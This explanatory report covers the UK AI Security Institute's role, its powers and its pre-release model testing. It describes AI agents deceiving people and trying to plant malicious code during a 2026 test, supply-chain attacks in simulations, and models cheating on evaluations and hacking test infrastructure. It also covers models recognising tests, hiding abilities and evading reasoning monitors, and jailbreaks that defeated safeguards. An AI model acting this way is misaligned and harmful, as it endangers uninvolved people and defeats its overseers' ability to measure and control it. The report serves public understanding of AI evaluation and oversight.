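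The best-known product of this work is Inspect, open-source software for writing and running evaluations, which the institute released in 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them, including which prompts and tools it uses, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Because the parts are separate, a tester can run the same tasks on another model, or give the same model better tools, and measure the difference. This is useful for elicitation, where weak tools can hide an ability. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. In June 2026 AISI released more of its research software in what it calls its Engineering Playbook.

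The second function is research on risks and ways to reduce them. The government funded it because testing alone might never be enough, since evaluations could have "fundamental limitations" as a way to assess risk. One early proposal was to study why evaluators underestimate what systems can do. The institute now also works on alignment and on control, meaning how people can supervise a model that doesn't behave as intended. The institute says its published research includes a series of large experiments, which appeared in the journal *Science*, on how conversational AI persuades people.

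The institute's third function is to inform government. The main public product of this work is the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which combines the institute's results from many models. An encyclopedia article, *AI Security Institute*, quotes the report's finding that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts with laboratory work they could not do before.

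Another of the institute's studies found that the leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister who learns that a closed model has a dangerous new cyber ability can therefore expect an open-weight model with the same ability, and with safeguards that users can remove, within about half a year.

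The fourth function is sharing knowledge abroad. The institute staffs the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AISI reported in 2024 that representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations contributed to the interim version. Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help. In 2026 AISI made an agreement with its Australian counterpart, and the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on working together. AISI's test of Anthropic's Mythos model that April led to more requests. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

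### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also announced that a new team would study criminal misuse of AI and that the institute would partner with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's expertise would help protect the country from people who wanted to use AI against it.

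Critics saw the new name as a change of purpose. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in the military and the security services. It argued that such systems themselves threaten national security because they have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. On this argument, the UK institute could end up helping the state adopt systems whose faults it should be exposing.

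The government's announcement had presented the change as a continuation. In it, Hogarth said the institute's focus "from the start has been on security", as Brian Sims reported for the magazine *Security Matters*. The record partly supports him, since the founding paper put both safety and security within the institute's remit and promised to draw on the defence and national security community. The first list of things to test included cyberattacks and weapons.

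But the same list included bias, discrimination and effects on democracy, which have since become less prominent in descriptions of the institute's work. In October 2025 a minister said the institute focused on the most serious emerging risks, such as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The research areas that AISI listed in June 2026 include the resilience of society and AI's influence on people's views, but not bias or discrimination.

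The institute kept its concern that people might lose control of AI after the change. Kyle told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and alignment, control and autonomy all remain on the institute's list. The change mainly narrowed its work on everyday social harms. Other British regulators deal with some of those harms, but few bodies outside the companies can test whether an unreleased model would help to build a weapon.

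### No power over release

The institute does not license, certify or forbid models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that the institute was "not a regulator" and would have no responsibility for decisions about release. The department also said the institute would not declare any system safe, because tests may not find the limits of what a model can do or prove that its safeguards work. As the department defines evaluations, a model cannot pass or fail one. This is scientifically honest, but it means there is no agreed result that would require anyone to act.

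The institute's findings are non-binding advice, and its methods differ from those of institutes elsewhere, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both submitted models, have objected to the lack of a common standard between the British and American institutes. The Inspect software solves only part of this problem, since two institutes can both use it and still choose different tasks, budgets and scoring rules. In April 2026 the government said it would use a meeting of the national institutes that July to publish best practice on evaluating models.

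Some MPs think the institute's advisory role is not enough. Anneliese Dodds told the Commons, as Hansard records, that the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Her example may reflect gaps in the institute's coverage more than its limited powers. xAI is not on CEPA's list of companies that have shared models before deployment, and such images fall largely outside the security risks the institute now concentrates on. Even with the power to block releases, the institute might have missed the problem if its remit had stayed the same.

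Another MP asked whether voluntary commitments through the institute were enough, given warnings that advanced AI could threaten human existence. According to Hansard, the minister answered that regulations already cover AI at the point of use, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government extend the law to unregulated chatbots. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, had made a similar argument in July 2025 when an MP asked about giving the institute statutory powers. According to Parallel Parliament, she said existing expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems.

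That approach suits a product with a known purpose, such as software that analyses medical scans, because a health regulator can judge it. It provides much less oversight of a general-purpose model that a developer has finished but not released, because nobody has yet put the model to a particular use. The risks AISI was set up to study arise largely at that stage.

### Access by consent

The institute began without any access rights. The companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their models, and the founding paper said only that the government "will seek" the same for the institute. The government hoped for "unhindered" evaluations and wanted companies to act when it identified a risk, but it could not require either.

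AISI can check companies' models against the government's secret knowledge about weapons or cyber operations, which few other testers can do. In return, it says, it gets a privileged view of how companies develop their models and can support their decisions about safety. This exchange has given it access to some very sensitive systems. In June 2026, according to Hansard, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release.

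The British government has also signed memoranda of understanding with the three leading developers that cover more than testing. The memorandum with Anthropic, from February 2025, is about "AI opportunities", and Anthropic presented it as a way to explore how AI could transform public services. The memorandum with OpenAI, from July 2025, covers the use of AI in government, investment in infrastructure, and sharing technical information with the institute. Google DeepMind's agreement with the institute, from December 2025, is for joint research on topics that include ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. It provides for sharing the company's models, data and ideas.

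These documents make cooperation easier but do not guarantee it. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The White House had asked developers to let American agencies finish their reviews first. British access resumed after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

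The institute's dependence on companies' consent also raises doubts about its independence, and it has other ties to the companies it tests. The government hopes that these companies will improve public services and invest in Britain. Many of the institute's senior staff used to work for them, and its founding paper invited companies to lend it employees. Sunak, who founded the institute, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. According to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs did not think the role could reasonably be seen as a reward for his decisions in office, but it noted that some of his policies could be seen as benefiting a company like Anthropic.

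None of this shows that the institute has softened a finding. Sunak had left office when he took the job, and people who have built frontier models are the most likely to know where to look for faults. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing. But outsiders can't easily tell whether it has held back, because much of what it finds goes privately to developers and ministers.

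Parliament could provide a check, but it has had trouble getting prompt responses from the institute. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. Because the institute has so few formal duties, regular questioning by MPs would be an easy way for it to show that it is independent.

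### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to Burnham, warning that AI companies were using their models to develop the next ones and that this was speeding up their work (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it that afternoon.

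Their main conclusion was that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were "highly uncertain" about this, but firmer that existing safety methods had "significant limitations". No reliable evidence showed that those methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

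The German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarised the evidence in the letter. OpenAI reported that for each day its researchers work, they each now direct AI agents through nearly six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete almost half of these several-hour research tasks without human help. At Anthropic, AI models lead 26% of research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimated from internal company data that models were improving about twice as fast as a result.

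Supervision has not kept up. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged around 100,000 records of their work, and people read about 50 of them. The company is relying on AI to decide what AI has done wrong, but AI monitors can miss violations. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known rule violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, although a human supervisor might have expected that to help.

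In 85% of the institute's trials, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. The letter also pointed out that developers use their strongest models internally for months before any state tester sees them, so the institute's usual tests come after much of the activity that worried its directors.

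The figures on how much research AI does came from the companies, which decide what to count and disclose. The institute could report those figures to the prime minister but had no right to inspect the companies' records, which leaves an important gap in the evidence. The institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, points out that progress could slow down as well as speed up. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The case for concern rests more on the combination of a fast rise in automated research and very little human review than on any single figure.

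### Proposals for a wider role

Burnham used the letter to expand the institute's work. Before the G20 summit in Miami, the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion, the Prime Minister's Office announced. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluation. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

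Burnham also told the committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and that those experts could work inside the AI laboratories (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Experts inside a company could watch how it uses unreleased models in its own research, which a test before launch cannot reveal. They would still need the company's permission unless Parliament changed the law, and permission might not be enough. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

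Two weeks before the letter, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that the institute rely less on early access and help build a British industry of private AI auditors. Inspect could become the industry's standard software, which would lower costs for new firms. The institute could also help set requirements for auditors of AI in critical services such as energy and water, and the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing bodies, could certify the firms that met them. Private firms would then do more of the routine testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate.

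They also want more research on problems that neither companies nor other governments have solved, such as verification (technical ways to check what a developer or another country is doing with AI) and a reliable way to identify agents and trace their actions. They think Britain is well placed to act as an "honest broker" because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers, the United States and China.

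The main objection to a wider role is that the institute has a limited number of specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff and say it should not become a research funder, although it already has more than £15 million for grants. They expect that doing fewer tests before release would free people for other work, whereas Burnham is asking for standards, help for other countries and more evaluations at once. Reducing the tests would also have a drawback that Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan doesn't fully address, because early access to models gives the institute much of its expertise, appeal to recruits and authority abroad.

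Giving the institute more responsibilities would not settle what powers it should have either. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the Commons science committee asked ministers in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In October, as calls for regulation grew, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. A legal right to test models would protect the institute from another interruption in access. But a law would work best if it guaranteed basic access and left room for the deeper voluntary cooperation the institute has built up.

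## Government tests of unreleased models and what they found

In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their reports are among the fullest public accounts of how the institutes use early access. Both models are now far behind the frontier, but the reports describe the tasks, tools and scoring in enough detail to show how such a test works.

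### The joint tests of 2024

In its first year AISI concentrated on systems that it expected to match or surpass the best general-purpose models. US AISI and UK AISI separately tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compares the model with three that were already public: the previous Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The comparison helps to show how much risk a release would add, because holding back a new model does little good if a public one can already do the same things. The tests of o1 covered the same areas except safeguards, and included the upgraded Sonnet among the comparison models.

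In the cyber tests, the models worked as agents on capture-the-flag challenges, in which they had to break into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. At each step, the testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it in an isolated environment and added the result to the record. For o1, the American institute allowed ten attempts at each of 40 public challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in the o1 technical report that a user who can easily check whether an attempt has worked can keep trying until one does.

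Before each full run, staff tested the model on a separate set of practice tasks and fixed any prompts or tools that were limiting its performance. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers, so staff adapted their agent software to help the model recover from errors and ran the whole set again.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best model compared with Sonnet | o1 | Best model compared with o1 |
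|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" cyber challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are small. On the American cyber challenges, Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. The o1 model solved 18, including every challenge that any comparison model had solved and three in cryptography that none of them had. Solving those three was the only clear new ability that the institutes reported for o1.

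The published British cyber figures for o1 are inconsistent. The summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, puts o1 ten points behind the best comparison model, but the technical report gives both models 46%. The comparison model's 46% is also hard to explain, because all four comparison models had been included in the Sonnet exercise a month earlier, when the best published score for the same level of task was 36%. The testers may not have run every model on every test, or they may have improved their agent software in between. Either way, these discrepancies support the institutes' warning that the scores do not provide a reliable comparison between models.

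Only the American institute published biology results; the British institute withheld its findings for both Sonnet and o1. The American tests used multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts in most categories, but when the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Tools also improved o1's answers. The questions measured skills useful in a laboratory, and a high score would not have shown that a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

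The worst result was that testers could get past Sonnet's safeguards. Most of the publicly available jailbreaks that the American testers tried worked. The British testers added some of their own and found that people could "routinely" get past the version of the safeguards they tested. The institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. The o1 tests produced no comparable finding, and the institutes' version of o1 lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release.

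In the Sonnet technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against treating the results as an indication that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested it for a limited time and spent much less than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks, so users with more time would probably get better performance from it. Anthropic and OpenAI both received the findings on their models before release. The public Sonnet results came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model, and the o1 results on 18 December, 13 days after the model. At release, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned the joint test only briefly, and OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) said the government evaluations were "not included in this report".

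### Weaknesses found and repaired in 2025

In 2025 both institutes put more work into finding specific flaws that a company could fix. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Some disguised requests got past the filters, and the institutes also developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic fixed individual flaws and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness that the universal jailbreak exploited.

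OpenAI's account of its work with the institutes, published that September, describes a more conventional security problem. The American institute found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. The American testers had received early access, but they found these flaws in the released product. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering changes, enforced its usage rules more strictly and trained its classifiers further.

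These are the clearest documented cases of government testers changing a commercial AI product. The details come mostly from the two companies, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success but little reason to invent embarrassing flaws. The repairs did not solve the underlying problem. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

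### The tests of 2026

By 2026 the best models could solve so many isolated cyber challenges that AISI needed harder tests. It built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many connected steps. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system.

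Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners. Britain's AISI published its results after the announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the result gave little information about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

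AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. The test networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the test could not show whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. But its performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and a determined attacker could use more.

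A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The increase from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself that the model had improved. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, since no model had completed that test before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

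OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the ranges, according to AISI. In July the British and American institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

Before OpenAI publicly released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack outside targets when instructed only to complete a cybersecurity test. Several AI systems had recently attacked real targets under similar instructions. AISI ran its test in a simulation, where another AI model generated the results of Astra's actions, so no real system was involved. The testers switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. Astra ran supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain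 attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). It also created fake identities to deceive developers. AISI reported a higher rate of unsanctioned attacks for Astra than for two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). It published these findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI published Astra's system card, the document in which a developer reports its own tests.

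OpenAI's own alignment tests had been more favourable, indicating that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, according to the company's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Both findings can be true, because a model may follow the rules more often across many kinds of work and still break them more often in one situation, here a cyber test with the filters off. OpenAI's average is more relevant to most customers, but without an outside tester the public would have seen only that average and not AISI's result, which matters more to anyone planning to let Astra do security work with access to the internet.

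The most striking capability result so far is from GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI has built, in all 12 of its attempts and without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. These results suggest that the true success rate under those conditions is probably at least 78%. But a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, which extra attempts cannot correct for, and the network again had no security team. When Thesis9 reported the result on 4 December, a version of the model with its safeguards on was already available to the public.

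Testing a model with its safeguards off measures how dangerous it would be if someone stole it or defeated those safeguards. It also indicates what trusted partners can do with a less restricted version. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of partners, and it did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. To judge the risk from the public version, an institute also has to test how well the added safeguards hold up.

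### Whether tests have changed releases

No developer is publicly known to have voluntarily cancelled or postponed a release because of an institute's findings. In one documented case, Anthropic released Sonnet after learning that government testers could routinely get around its safeguards. That decision was defensible at the time because competing models had the same weakness and Sonnet's measured abilities were mostly close to theirs, so a delay would have denied attackers little capability.

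Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too powerful for general release, but there is no public evidence that AISI's results caused that decision. Anthropic announced the restriction together with the model, and AISI's results, published later, supported the company's caution. OpenAI likewise relied on its own tests to classify GPT-6 Astra. In those tests, the model broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the company's "critical" level of cyber ability, which requires stronger safeguards, as *Path to Astra* explains.

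Developers do not always wait for a government's test results before releasing a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it withheld from AISI for a time, to approved partners on 1 September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In June 2026, the US government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market through an export-control order, with which Anthropic had to comply.

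The public record probably understates the tests' influence. A company that delays a launch by a week to fix a problem has no reason to announce it, and an institute may keep quiet to preserve its access. Still, the documented effects are nearly all repairs to safeguards or software, partly because a flaw in a filter has an obvious fix, while there is no obvious response to a finding that a model took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer could give the institutes' capability tests more weight by announcing in advance which results would make it delay a release or restrict who can use the model.

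### Late changes and unreliable results

Test results apply to the version tested. AISI's first test of Mythos Preview suggested that it could not complete Cooling Tower, but that conclusion was out of date within about a month. The version of o1 that testers had handled tools badly, and they could not say how a better-optimised one would perform. Retesting the final version would solve this problem, but it would take time when the developer is most eager to launch.

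Testing takes even longer when models cheat. AISI defines cheating as using a shortcut that the task's rules forbid or that its designers did not intend, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating tried it some of the time. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and went as far as running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

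Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore uses an automated monitor and has staff read the records of its published capability tests. It believes no undetected cheating has inflated those results but acknowledges that it can't be certain. AISI warned that faster release cycles could make these checks hard to complete, and said that cheating had already significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

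Another difficulty is that models may recognise when they are being tested. In late 2025 AISI asked four leading models to distinguish its simulated coding sessions from real ones, and they did little better than chance. A year later GPT-6.2 Astra recognised most of the institute's disguised tests. The experiments used different methods, so the figures do not measure a trend, but they suggest that disguises that work on one generation of models may fail on the next. Test environments can also reveal a lot about the tester. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated part of its own research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

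A model that recognizes a test can bias the result in either direction. It may hide an ability, or behave better because it expects to be watched. There is some evidence of models hiding abilities. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. But a model that suspects its environment isn't real might attack more freely than it would on the open internet. This is a reason for caution about AISI's supply-chain result, although the result is hard to dismiss because attacks on real targets led to the test.

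Developers' own reports have the same problems. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's report were difficult to verify. Government tests are valuable partly because someone other than the developer runs them, even when they cover only a few of the same questions.

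### Risks before the outside test

Even a perfect test just before release would come too late for some risks. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argued that AI's progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI had accepted much the same point for Astra, saying that models with cyber abilities like Astra's need safeguards both during development and before deployment. Those safeguards have to prevent both unauthorised actions by the model and misuse by outsiders.

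In April 2026, AISI simulated the use of models inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The models tested included pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. A model that sabotaged such research could make its successors less safe without anyone noticing. A simulation can test for this without risking real damage, but it cannot fully reproduce how a company uses its models, including the permissions it gives them and how closely its staff check their work.

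AISI has also tested the monitors that developers use to supervise their models internally. This may be a better use of limited access than another capability test, because monitors have to work throughout development, while a capability score applies to only one version of a model. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, although mostly in tests that instructed the models to try.

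In the October guidance, AISI proposed working with developers on good practice that could later become formal technical standards. It did not ask for a legal power to inspect development, and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". This approach uses the companies' knowledge of their own systems, but it lets developers decide when any outside test takes place.

The tests can also be dangerous to run. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, and it then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It could not resume most of its evaluations until around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were released during the pause.

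## The 2026 incident during a UK government test

The test that led to AISI's pause began as a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 runs on the two ranges. In 10 of these, between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI disclosed this on 4 August in its *Incident Report* (2026). OpenAI (2026) had announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer during one of the company's own evaluations.

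### What happened and how AISI noticed

The agents' task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also tried to deceive other people directly, and one left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge.

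AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These shares are a poor guide to how often each model would do the same elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. GPT-5.6 Sol's run also involved access credentials from another agent, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. The five models with no incidents averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still complete nine independent runs without an incident about one time in eight.

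On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes. Within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run, isolated the machines and declared a security incident. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models, then checked all 122 runs with automated searches and by hand.

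Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity happened, about the incident. Together they removed what the agents had left there and notified the users whom the agents had approached. AISI also contacted the other affected parties, worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, and asked METR for an independent review. It found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test. Besides the maintainer, a member of the public had become suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

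### Why the agents did it

The agents used an internet connection that AISI had deliberately given them. None broke out of the sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. AISI also found that a fault in its instructions had, in some runs, led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. The word "unprompted" in Out-Law's headline, *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, is therefore a little too strong for those runs. But the agent behaved the same way in other runs, where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

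AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. AISI wrote that it had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

It is harder to establish whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for AISI. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. That conclusion happened to be true, because the people in these simulations were not real. More troublingly, the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

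If a model writes that its victim is imaginary, a monitor reading the test records may take the attack for harmless role-play. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

### The pause and the repairs

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. One was tighter control of internet access. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and staff now have to justify internet access for each cyber test, which used to be granted by default. Another was monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task while a test is running. In July the only alarm had come from general security software, three days after the unsanctioned activity began.

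The third change was to the tests. Designers now have to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance what it could do in that case. Extra checks are meant to ensure that an agent can solve each task by the intended route.

By 1 October AISI had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, and could resume most of its evaluations. It described this as the first phase of the work, so some testing and security improvements remained to be done. By December its most demanding tests were producing results again. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had also beaten the institute's hardest cyber range.

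AISI had also promised to search its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is difficult. The company found three incidents in roughly 141,000 records of its own cyber evaluations, then discovered that its search had missed a set of records containing a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. The wider search found nothing else of similar severity.

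### Criticism of the institute

The day after the disclosure, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote, "It happened again," and said the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. AISI defended its testing in its report, writing that open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in frontier evaluations and that its own procedures had caught the problem. It described the setting as a controlled evaluation and called the problem "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover".

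That last description is generous, because although AISI controlled its own machines, the maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test and could not have known that the people pressuring them did not exist. The institute's best defence is that it published within a week, gave the number of runs and actions, and listed its own mistakes.

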